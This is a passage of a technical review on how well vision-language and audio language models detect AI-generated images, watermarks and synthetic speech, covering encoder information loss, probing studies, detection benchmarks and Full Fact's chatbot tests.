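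In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the connector, which comes after the encoder, in three open models: LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each picture, they listed the most similar pictures according to the encoder's output, then did the same with the connector's output. The two lists overlapped by less than 62% in every model, and by only about 10% in Qwen2.5-VL.

The connector can change an image's list of neighbours without losing information. LLaVA's connector puts out four times as many numbers as it takes in, so it doesn't need to discard anything. Li and colleagues also measured how often a search of bird photographs returned a correct match in its top five results. The connector lowered this rate from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2, but raised it from 11.7% to 26.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. By the data-processing inequality, Qwen2.5-VL's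 connector can't have added information about the birds, so it must have rearranged the numbers to give more weight to similarity in what the pictures showed. Such a rearrangement could easily make a pixel trace harder to find without deleting it.

Li and colleagues then trained networks to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's output. On questions about photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches containing the answer were hard to rebuild. In one case it misread a number, and the patches showing the missed digit were among the ten that the network rebuilt worst. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link between reconstruction and accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may also reflect the limits of the rebuilding network. Their results therefore only suggest that signal is lost before the language model, and they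 concern visible details such as digits, which are much coarser than generator traces.

### Information that reaches the model and goes unused

The evidence for unused information is stronger. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, took six open vision-language models and blurred the part of each picture that a question was about. To measure the effect on the answer, Zhang compared the model's probabilities for the next word before and after:

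VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_blurred, q) )

Here x is the picture, q is the question and f gives the probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the samples scored below 0.05, so the blur barely changed the probabilities.

Zhang then selected 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL hardly reacted and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred from clean pictures. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. Qwen3-VL had the lowest rate, partly because of how Zhang picked the samples. The other five models' rates, 6% to 11%, are more informative.

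An unchanged answer can still be correct. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, and nobody asked the models whether the picture was blurred. On one benchmark about which objects a picture contains, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the samples to which it was least sensitive. So Zhang's experiment shows that a change in the signal got through the encoder but then had little influence on the answer. It doesn't show where after the encoder that influence ended, or how the models would have done if asked about blur.

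Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked further inside the models, using edits that did change the correct answer. In a typical pair of pictures, one shows an ostrich and the other shows the same ostrich with a third leg. On 197 such pairs, the smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer to both pictures.

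Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the count from the model's internal numbers at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a classifier at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For a larger Qwen2.5-VL model, the figure was 62.5%. So in about half of the smaller model's errors, the true count was readable inside the model before it answered with the familiar one. In the other half, the information may never have reached the middle layers, or the classifiers may have been unable to read it.

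They also intervened in the smaller model. While it processed an ordinary picture, they replaced its internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from the edited picture, one layer at a time. This shifted the score of the true count, relative to the familiar one, by only 0.067 at layer 26, but by 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last layer. The late layers clearly control the answer. The weak effect of earlier swaps is harder to interpret, because the layers that follow can still attend to the ordinary picture and overwrite the swapped state.

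Something similar happens with artistic style, which depends more on texture than a count of legs does. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found that on 33.3% of the style questions in one benchmark, the language model contained the correct information but its answer did not reflect it. In LLaVA-OneVision, the model they examined most closely, information useful for outlining objects became easier to read over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rapidly became harder to read. Liu and colleagues think the later layers switch to producing text.

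Why would a model carry information that it doesn't use? Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, proposes that a language model trained mostly on text can extract only what resembles the patterns it learned from text. If S is some property of the input and Z stands for the numbers the language model receives, the unused part is

Δ = I(Z;S) − GMI

The generalised mutual information (GMI) is the most information about S that a decoder with a fixed way of scoring words can extract. The data-processing inequality limits the first term, I(Z;S). But even if Z contains all the information about S, a low GMI will keep that information out of the answer.

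Billa's most telling result comes from speech, where extra training on emotion raised a model's accuracy at naming the speaker's emotion from 17.3% to 61.8%, while a probe's accuracy rose by only 7.5%. Most of the information the model needed was apparently already present before the training. Billa found a weaker mismatch for pictures, so the theory may explain less about vision.

### Can the language model make up for a weak encoder?

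If the encoder does its job badly, the language model can sometimes do part of it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this with parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. An ear is hard to recognise from its own patches alone, so the model has to combine them with the rest of the picture. They stopped patches from exchanging information in the encoder, in the language model, or in both, across 2,840 regions of 567 pictures.

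Blocking both the encoder and the language model from combining patches made the parts much harder to identify. Blocking only the language model made little difference, since the encoder had already combined the patches. With only the encoder blocked, the language model recovered most of the lost performance by combining the patches itself.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the contents of every patch still reached the language model, which only had to redo the combining. The model could not have worked out from any amount of context whether an averaged row of grey levels had once alternated. It can compensate for poorly organised information, and in principle it might do so for a pixel trace that the encoder passed on in an awkward form, but Takishita and colleagues did not test this.

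Some recent models have no separate encoder. They convert the pixels of each patch with a single linear step and leave everything else to the language model. This might preserve low-level artifacts better, because the pixels don't first pass through an encoder trained on captions.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) compared a model that has a pretrained visual encoder with one that doesn't, by measuring how much a picture helps each predict the accompanying text. Each model was tested with the real picture, a plain grey picture, and a version with its patches shuffled, which destroys the layout but preserves the colours and textures inside each patch. With shuffled pictures, the two models predicted the text about equally well on five of six types of image. The encoder's advantage appeared only when the layout was intact, and it was largest for reading text in documents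 and screenshots.

Larger models without an encoder have caught up on much of this. On document images, Gemma 4 12B and two other families of encoder-free models gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats per token from the layout (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models that have an encoder. Dropping the encoder makes little difference at that scale, but it is unclear whether it helps with artifacts. Ge and colleagues measured the prediction of text, and a caption or a transcribed document is the same whether or not the picture has been through a decompressor. Training on such text therefore does little to teach a model to use the trace, even if the pixels reach the model intact.

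### What happens to a generator's trace

Most of these experiments used visible content or heavy blur, and a generator's trace is fainter. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closest to following a real trace through a model in *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception*. They ran 35,000 photographs through the compressor and decompressor of Stable Diffusion 2.1, then trained linear probes to separate originals from copies at successive layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

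The probes reached about 81% accuracy at every depth, where chance is 50%. Lin and colleagues call this ineffective, and Nebioglu and colleagues tested a specialised, frequency-based detector that did better, though on copies of other pictures. Some of the trace may therefore be lost before the language model, or exist in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the probes still scored well above chance, and they can't have relied on content, because the originals and copies show the same scenes. Their accuracy also stayed steady across depths, which suggests that the language model's layers do not erase the trace.

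When Lin and colleagues asked the same model whether pictures were real, it scored 50.18%, about chance, on GenImage, a collection with images from eight generators. This is well below 81%, but the pictures were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the model failed to use a trace it had received. A decisive test would ask the model about the same copies that the probes could separate. The comparison is also uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction. The model may represent the difference without having learned to link it to the word "fake". Teaching it that link is hard because training on the trace can damage what the model knows about content.

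None of these experiments shows a model misreading a trace. Showing that would require answers that move consistently in the wrong direction, as Gemini 2.5's did on pairs of portraits.

Anthropic tells developers that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and that they should not rely on it for this. The advice is sensible, but "cannot" overstates the model's limits. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 did far better than chance on portraits, whether from pixel traces or from visible content. The model cannot perceive detail that resizing has averaged away, but when a picture arrives at full size, the evidence more often suggests that the model does not use the detail it receives.

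## How well do general models tell AI-generated images from photographs?

The simplest test is to give a model a picture, ask whether it is a photograph, and count the right answers. Salamon and colleagues did this with six models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, using 50 photographs of faces and 50 generated faces from each of seven image generators. The prompt told the model to act as a forensic analyst and gave no examples. In a second round, they tested the models on pairs, each with one photograph and one generated face.

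| Model | Single pictures | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% |

Each figure averages seven scores, one per generator, and accuracy depended at least as much on the generator as on the model. Across the six models, accuracy on single pictures averaged 80.6% for pictures from Flux.2 Pro and 50.4% for pictures from Gemini 3. On the Gemini 3 pictures, accuracy ranged from 36.2% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for Gemini 3 itself. Overall, though, models were not reliably better at judging pictures from their own company's generators.

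The 50.4% may be accuracy on a mix of photographs and Gemini 3's pictures, although Salamon and colleagues describe it as the share of Gemini 3's pictures that the models recognised as fake. Each test picture came at random from either the photographs or one generator's set, and they don't report the proportions. If half were photographs, a model could score 50% by calling everything real. Another part of their study hints that the main scores do include photographs. When Gemini judged only generated pictures, it flagged 94% of those from Google's generator as fake, yet neither Gemini model had scored above 80% on Google's pictures in the main test. A tendency to call too many pictures fake would produce both results if the main scores include photographs.

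The pairs avoid this problem because exactly one picture in each is fake. They should also be easier. An unbiased judge that gets 78.8% of single pictures right has a d′ of about 1.6, and should get about 87% of pairs right by picking the more suspicious picture. GPT-5 and GPT-4o gained roughly that much on pairs, GPT-5.2 gained less, and the other three models did worse than on single pictures. Small differences may not be meaningful, though, because the published percentages are consistent with about 140 to 150 answers per model and generator, and with that many answers each score could be off by 8 points by chance.

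Newer models do better, at least on older fakes. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored above the young adults' average in both accuracy and d′ in July 2026. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had generated the fakes in July 2025 as counterparts of real portraits. Before the test, the models saw labelled examples that included one fake from each generator. No published test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on this task had been found by early December 2026, so it is unclear how well the strongest models detect fakes from the newest generators.

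*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four general models on 1,200 generated pictures of the kind that might be used as evidence in court. It reports catch rates separately, which makes its results easier to interpret.

| Generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by general models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan 3 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.4% | 40.3% |
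| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux 2 | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.5% | 5.9% |

The models did slightly better than people on the two easiest generators and far worse on the others. A low catch rate can come from a high threshold for calling an image fake as well as from poor perception, and people may also have rejected more of the real pictures. Three specialised detectors also did poorly, catching between none and 9.2% of the same fakes.

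A model can label almost everything as real. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested models on video clips of crisis events. With each of three instructions, GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99.2% of the real clips but caught only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes, for a balanced accuracy of about 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the test, caught more than half of the fakes, but its balanced accuracy was only about 63%.

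### A watermark that a decoder can read

It is hard to know which traces an ordinary fake image contains. A watermark is easier to study because someone put it there on purpose. Google adds an invisible one, called SynthID, to pictures from its generators.

A simple invisible watermark works like this. A secret pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and software adds a small multiple of the pattern to the picture. To read the mark, a decoder subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies by the pattern's value there, and averages the results:

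S = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel, x̄ is the average brightness and wᵢ is the pattern's value at that pixel. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so S is close to zero. In a marked picture, S is close to the strength of the mark. If a picture has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and their brightness has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, S varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 50/1,024, or 0.05. A mark of one grey level gives an S of about 1, which is 20 standard deviations above zero, although hardly anyone could see a change of one level in 255.

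The decoder succeeds because it has the pattern and can add up a million small matches between the pattern and the image. Instead of a fixed pattern, SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trained together, one to write the mark and one to read it. Google designed the mark to survive ordinary cropping and compression. A general model has neither the pattern nor the reading network, unless someone connects it to one.

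Salamon and colleagues tested whether the SynthID watermark helps Gemini recognize AI-generated pictures. Pictures from Gemini's website also carry a visible logo, a four-pointed sparkle in the lower right corner. Gemini flagged all 50 test pictures as AI-generated when they had both the logo and the watermark, and 45 when the logo was cropped off but the watermark remained. It also flagged all 50 pictures in a comparison set that had neither the logo nor an intact watermark.

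Gemini clearly made some use of the visible logo. But it missed five pictures that carried the SynthID watermark and identified every picture without it as fake, which we would not expect if it could read the watermark. Salamon and colleagues suggest that the watermark may hide some of the flaws that models look for. That is possible, but the pictures in the comparison set had also passed through another image model, which could have added new flaws. The sets contained no photographs, so a model that labeled every picture "fake" would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show that the watermark makes AI-generated images harder to detect, and it gives no sign that Gemini could read the watermark.

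### Fakes with and without visible flaws

If general models mostly notice what they can put into words, they should do well on fakes with visible mistakes and badly on those without. *Mirage* (Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal, 2025) compares the two kinds. Its own dataset, also called Mirage, has 5,000 real photographs and 5,000 generated pictures with flaws such as malformed anatomy or impossible physics. Chameleon, the other dataset, contains 11,170 fakes chosen because people find them almost indistinguishable from photographs.

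Sharma and colleagues gave both collections to Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, and to several specialised detectors. The strongest detector on Chameleon was CODE, which learns to separate real from generated pictures by comparing many examples of each. The d′ values in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge and collection | Fakes caught | Photographs accepted | d′ |
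|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on Mirage | 90.1% | 99.1% | 3.7 |
| CODE on Mirage | 81.4% | 95.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen on Chameleon | 15.5% | 96.9% | 0.85 |
| CODE on Chameleon | 76.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 |

Qwen beat every detector on the flawed AI-generated images but missed most of the clean ones. The catch rates exaggerate its disadvantage on Chameleon. CODE caught five times as many fakes there, but it also mislabeled about ten times as many photographs as fake, so its lead in sensitivity (d′) is modest. Qwen's sensitivity fell steeply between the two collections, but a good part of its poor catch rate came from a bias against labeling images fake.

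The way Sharma and colleagues built Mirage also favours Qwen, because they selected pictures with flaws that another Qwen model could name. They had that model list the visible flaws in each candidate picture, dropped pictures with fewer than five, and kept those that best matched a description of their flaws. A manual check of 1,000 pictures found that 99.3% did have the kind of flaws they wanted. Qwen's result on Mirage shows that a general model can be an excellent judge of describable errors, but it overstates how often such a judge would succeed on unsorted generated pictures.

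When Sharma and colleagues told Qwen to reason and list the flaws before giving its verdict, its catch rate fell from 90.1% to 67.1% on Mirage and from 15.5% to 5.2% on Chameleon. They suggest that the longer task distracted the model from the decision.

### Scientific figures

People who don't work with microscope images are much less likely to spot mistakes in generated ones than in generated faces or street scenes. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,795 real images from scientific papers with 8,210 forgeries from 25 generators. Some forgeries are entirely artificial, while others are real images in which a generator changed only one region.

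The first task was to decide whether an image was real, partly forged or entirely forged. GPT-4.1 did best among the 25 general models, with 66.3%, while people scored 44.2%. The best specialised detector, AIDE, scored 79.5%, but most of the detectors only had to choose between "real" and "forged", whereas the general models had three possible verdicts and could also answer "not sure".

A bigger problem with AIDE's 79.5% accuracy is that always answering "forged" may have scored higher. If the test used all the images, 82% of them were forged, so that answer would have been right 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives both equal weight. Always answering "forged" would earn about 45% on that measure, and AIDE got 44.7%. Another detector, DDA, got 67.1%, which suggests it could tell forged images from real ones to some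 extent, even though AIDE had the highest accuracy.

General models were stronger at tasks closer to reading. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether the lettering in an image showed signs of AI generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. When they outlined an edited region and asked whether something had been inserted, removed or altered, GPT-5.1 scored 60.1% and people scored 68.0%. General models had the best scores among machines on these tasks partly because the specialised detectors don't answer such questions.

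Blurring, compressing or rescaling the images hurt the picture-only detectors badly but changed the general models' results much less. This is consistent with general models relying little on fine pixel traces. Their robustness is also a practical advantage when a file has been through several websites before anyone checks it. Both kinds of system were worse at recognising edits to one region than wholly generated images, and the general models did worse on dense images such as stained tissue than on charts and diagrams.

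### Training on one kind of clue at a time

None of these tests separates what a model can perceive from what it has learned to look for. General models may miss pixel traces only because they have not been taught which ones matter. *AlignGemini* tested this with two models and three sets of training images.

One model was Qwen-VL, a vision-language model. The other was DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions and produces no text. Each went through three separate kinds of training:

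- Pixel traces only. The fakes were photographs copied through a generator's compressor and decompressor.
- Semantic errors only. The fakes were implausible scenes from GPT-4o, with heavy processing to suppress their pixel traces.
- A mixture of both.

The researchers then tested every version on both kinds of clue, first with pictures from the generators used in training and then with pictures from generators new to the model. The second test matters more because a detector in use will keep receiving pictures from new generators.

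Qwen-VL was already good at detecting semantic errors, and training on them brought an improvement that carried over to new generators. It remained largely insensitive to pixel traces even after training on them. DINOv2, by contrast, learned to detect pixel traces, including in images from new generators, but what it learned about semantic errors transferred poorly. Training on both kinds of flaw did not make either model good at both, and it made each worse at the task that suited it.

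The finished detector, also called AlignGemini, therefore uses a separate model for each job. A Qwen model checks for implausible content, DINOv2 checks for pixel traces, and the system labels a picture fake if either model flags it. It averaged 91.8% on five collections of pictures from the internet. Training a single Qwen model on the same mixed material did help somewhat on these pictures, raising its average from 70.7% to 76.6%, but that was still well below the two-model system.

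To measure the two abilities separately, the same researchers built a benchmark called AIGI-Now from nine recent generators. For each generator, they took 1,000 photographs and their captions. In one half of the benchmark, the generator made pictures from the original captions, and the researchers saved these pictures with the same file compression as the photographs. In the other half, they first rewrote the captions to make the scenes absurd, for example with traffic lights that rain upward. They then degraded all the pictures in this half so heavily that little of the pixel traces remained.

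Nine of the ten earlier detectors in the comparison scored below 58% on the absurd scenes, close to chance, and the tenth scored 70.0%. AlignGemini scored 93.4% on those scenes and 92.6% on the other half. The benchmark is a big improvement on a single accuracy figure, but neither half is a clean test. An image generated from a caption doesn't show the same scene as the photograph, so a judge might recognise it by its composition or polish instead of its pixels. Melting luggage is also much easier to notice than a slightly wrong shadow, so high scores on the absurd half don't show that a model can find the subtle errors a careful forger would leave.

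### A limit of general models, or of one recipe?

*AlignGemini* interprets the experiment as evidence of a mismatch between vision-language models and pixel traces. Training on captions could explain such a mismatch, because it does little to teach a model to tell a photograph from its decompressed copy. DINOv2, by contrast, was trained without captions.

But DINOv2 is also a general-purpose model, used for many visual tasks and not designed to detect fakes, so the experiment compares two generalists. One has to answer in words, while the other passes a list of numbers to a small classifier, and the classifier may account for much of the difference. Earlier probes of a Qwen model could tell photographs from their decompressed copies about 81% of the time, so the model's internal representations do retain some of the trace.

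The training may also have been unequal. In the finished detector, Qwen learned from pairs of preferred and rejected written answers, with small adjustments over a single pass through the data. DINOv2 learned directly from the labels "real" and "fake", at a learning rate 100 times higher. If the controlled comparison used similar recipes, Qwen's training did much less to teach it the pixel traces. A conclusion about vision-language models in general would require training both models in the same way and trying several vision-language models with different encoders.

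Other results are mixed. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* reports later AIGI-Now scores for ARA, a detector built on a modern general-purpose vision encoder. ARA averages about 83% on the pixel halves and 92% on the absurd ones, so a detector built on a general encoder can do fairly well on both. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) likewise reports that classifiers on unmodified general encoders beat specialised designs, especially on pictures from the internet.

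*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) goes further and uses no generated images for training. Its method, SaySee, uses a vision-language model to compare a picture with descriptions of AI-generated images, and uses real photographs to correct for influences that words can't capture. It did better than trained detectors on 24 test sets, though it did less well on the latest generators than on the standard benchmarks. Some vision-language models must therefore have learned a usable notion of "AI-generated" from their original training, which may rest on pixel traces, visible style or both.

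Fine-tuned vision-language models perform less consistently. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), one such model, FakeVLM, scored 50.4 out of 100 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the picture-only detector B-Free scored 98.9. On the much newer GPT-Image-2, another detector based on a vision-language model, SIDA, scored 74.3 and B-Free scored 72.1. Such large differences between two models of the same broad type are hard to explain by a single limit that applies to them all.

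In *AlignGemini*, ordinary fine-tuning did not teach Qwen-VL to recognise pixel traces in a way that carried over to new generators. This is a useful warning to anyone who plans to turn a chatbot into a forensic tool by fine-tuning it on labelled fakes. But it doesn't establish that a general model can't learn to recognise these traces, so the most reasonable conclusion is narrower than the one the paper draws.

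### Chatbots and breaking news

Most people who ask a chatbot about a suspicious picture use the model without fine-tuning it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing this kind of use in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini. In an account published in August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months.

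About a dozen of these were AI-generated or otherwise fake pictures and videos that at least one chatbot called real before the fact check appeared. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, and several models accepted a generated view of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, dismissing real footage of a market fire in 2020 as AI-generated. Many of the remaining errors involved real footage from the wrong place or year, which can't be detected from traces in the pixels.

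Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the chatbot may have been able to find published corrections. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model never opened the link, it did not see the image or video, so its answer is not evidence of how well it perceives them.

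Every model that had been fooled by the Ryanair picture answered correctly once Full Fact's article was online, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they changed their answers about other fakes. This suggests that the right answers came from the articles. Looking up a reliable source is a sensible way to check a picture, and often a better one than examining it, but it fails in the first hours after an event, when the fake is already spreading and no one has published a fact-check.

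## Do audio models judge the sound or the words?

Signal and meaning are easier to separate in speech than in pictures, because people can say the same sentence in a different voice or tone. Researchers can change the sound but keep the words, or make the two contradict each other, to see which one an audio language model follows.

### From sound wave to language model

*ALLM4ADD* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how sound enters the Qwen-Audio models, in steps that resemble those for pictures. Software converts sound sampled 16,000 times a second into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid showing the energy in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, an encoder built for speech recognition, turns the grid into a shorter sequence of lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the question.

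Some detail is gone before the encoder starts. At 16,000 samples a second, a recording can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz. The mel scale then imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low frequencies and wide bands for high ones. One common version converts a frequency f, in hertz, into

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

and makes the bands equally wide in m. The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz takes up 35% of the scale below 8,000 Hz, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only 5%. The grid also omits phase, the exact timing of each wave within its cycle. None of this matters much for recognising words, but a voice synthesiser may leave traces in exactly these places. Some specialised detectors therefore use evenly spaced bands, which keep more high-frequency detail, and others read the raw wave.

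The encoder's training also encourages it to drop detail. The correct transcript of "I'll be there at six" is the same whether the speaker is angry, elderly or synthetic, so ignoring those differences helps a speech recogniser. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) looked for this effect by training probes at successive layers of Audio Flamingo 3. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, the probes were more accurate on early or middle layers of the encoder than on its last layer, which normally feeds the language model. Their accuracy often dropped again at the connector. CLAP, an encoder trained to match recordings with written descriptions, kept more acoustic information in its late layers.

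The loss is only partial, though. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of a Qwen model on labelled clips and left the encoder unchanged, the model detected synthetic speech with an equal error rate of 1.3%. In that collection, at least, a usable trace of the synthesis must have survived both the spectrogram and the encoder.

### Asking whether a voice is synthetic

Without such training, the same family of models did poorly. Gu and colleagues tested four Qwen models on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real, synthesised and converted speech, using five differently worded questions. The models' average accuracy was between 10% and 14%.

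The scores are much lower than guessing would give because the models leaned strongly toward "real" and some undecided answers counted as wrong. About 90% of the clips are fake, so a model that calls every clip real scores about 10%. One of the four called every clip real with all five questions. Specialised detectors trained on the collection's own training clips had equal error rates between 0.8% and 8.2% on the same test.

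Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models*, removed the imbalance by using 7,355 real and 7,355 fake clips from ASVspoof. They tested Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, which has a second encoder for general sounds, on these clips and on In-the-Wild, a more varied collection in which 63% of the clips are real. The table shows zero-shot accuracy.

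| Instruction | Qwen2-Audio, ASVspoof | SALMONN, ASVspoof | Qwen2-Audio, In-the-Wild | SALMONN, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "bonafide" or "spoof" | 34% | 46% | 66% | 54% |
| Answer "yes" or "no" | 36% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Same, with typical flaws described | 43% | 45% | 51% | 39% |

The best figure, 66%, is barely above the 63% a model would get by calling every In-the-Wild clip real. SALMONN's 50% came with an average F1 score of 0.33, the score for giving the same answer to every clip in a balanced set. The last instruction listed signs such as a monotonous tone, a robotic texture and clicks, but it did not lift either model above chance on ASVspoof. Telling a model what to listen for evidently does not help if it cannot connect the words to the sound.

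Qwen2-Audio's score of 34% is low enough to suggest that it misread some trace. The evidence is only weak, because Chuchra and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong format, which may have left unequal numbers of real and fake clips.

The specialised detectors quoted for comparison reached up to 98% on the full, unbalanced ASVspoof collection. On In-the-Wild, they scored between 33% and 66%, no better than the general models. The specialised detectors' large advantage seems to depend on test clips that resemble their training clips. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN are also fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

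### When the voice contradicts the words

Paralinguistic cues, such as tone, apparent age and emotion, convey how something is said or who is speaking. Most people hear them without training, so they are an easier test than traces of synthesis. If a model ignores an obviously elderly voice, there is little reason to trust it to detect a faint irregularity in the waveform.

Pang and colleagues built a test called VoxParadox from 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words make a false claim about the voice. An elderly-sounding speaker might claim to be a child, and the model has to pick the speaker's age group from a list. The clips cover ten properties, including age, gender, emotion, pitch and the number of speakers. For most properties, the researchers controlled the sound directly, for instance by choosing a voice of known age or changing the pitch with software. Speech recognition software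 confirmed that each clip contained the intended words, and people checked a sample of 200.

Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 15%, and 64% of answers matched the false claim in the words. GPT-4o Audio answered 9% of questions correctly and matched the false claim on 82%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25%, compared with 51% on an ordinary test of the same kind of listening. Most questions had four options, so random guessing would have scored higher than most of the models.

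The clearest evidence that the words were overriding the sound comes from playing the clips backwards, which raised GPT-4o Audio's accuracy from 9% to 44% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 17% to 39%. Reversed speech has no intelligible words but keeps its pitch, loudness and timbre. Reversal adds no information about the voice, so the models must already have been able to use some of the sound.

Probes of Audio Flamingo 3 support this explanation. They recovered the voice's true properties far more accurately than the model's answers did. The speaker-identity probe's accuracy even rose in the deeper layers of the language model, while the model's answers stayed poor. Billa's experiment on emotion also supports the explanation, because a little training let the model use information it already had.

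Results varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted speakers correctly in 92.5% of the clips despite false claims about their number, and Audio Flamingo 2, which uses a CLAP encoder, identified gender correctly in 99%. VoxParadox shows whether models follow the sound or the words when the two conflict, but real speakers rarely describe their own voices falsely, so it overstates how often a model would be wrong about everyday speech.

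### Hearing a cue without using it

In ordinary use, the words are more likely to be neutral than false. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested neutral words in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, with models acting as judges of voice assistants. They synthesised 189 neutral remarks, each in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Each version had its own suitable reply. The judge either heard one version and had to choose between the two replies, or heard both and had to match each to its reply.

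The table shows accuracy when the instructions told the judge to pay attention to emotion and tone. Chance is 50% in both columns.

| Judge | One recording | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% |

Matching two recordings should be somewhat easier than judging one, as with pairs of pictures. But an unbiased judge that scores 65.3% on single recordings, as Gemini 3 Pro does, should reach only about 71% on pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 91%. One likely reason for the larger gap is that a judge may prefer one reply for its wording. If the preference is strong, a judge given one recording at a time picks the same reply for both emotions, so one of its two choices must be wrong. A judge given both recordings must match each with a different reply, so the preference cancels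 out. It can also compare the two voices directly, without needing to know how the speaker normally sounds.

Miller and colleagues then tested the steps of the task separately, asking each judge to name the emotion in the recording and to choose a reply when the instructions stated the emotion in writing. Even on items where Gemini 3 Pro got both right, it chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so its performance was about halfway between guessing and perfect. GPT-4o more often failed to name the emotion.

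Longer conversations, in which the user became frustrated at one of two points, were even harder. The right reply depended on which of the assistant's mistakes had caused the frustration. All 11 judges scored between 48% and 55% when they heard one version, even with a hint to follow the change in emotion. Human listeners scored between 88% and 92% on a sample. On the short remarks, people scored between 62% and 100%, so some of those items may have been unclear. The pattern of errors on short remarks was nearly the same with recordings of human speakers, so synthetic speech is unlikely to have caused the failures.

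A model can also give the right answer because of the wrong sound. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3-Omni correctly reported a creaking door in a mixture of creaks and footsteps. Its score for "present" was 3.63 on the mixture and 2.87 when only the footsteps remained, but 0.88 when only the creaking remained. The footsteps apparently contributed more to the answer than the creaking did.

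### Ties, positions and borrowed labels

In many speech evaluations, a judge chooses the better of two recordings. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on 5,175 such pairs. Each judge decided which recording better matched a requested style, speed, emphasis, age or gender, and in most categories it could also declare a tie.

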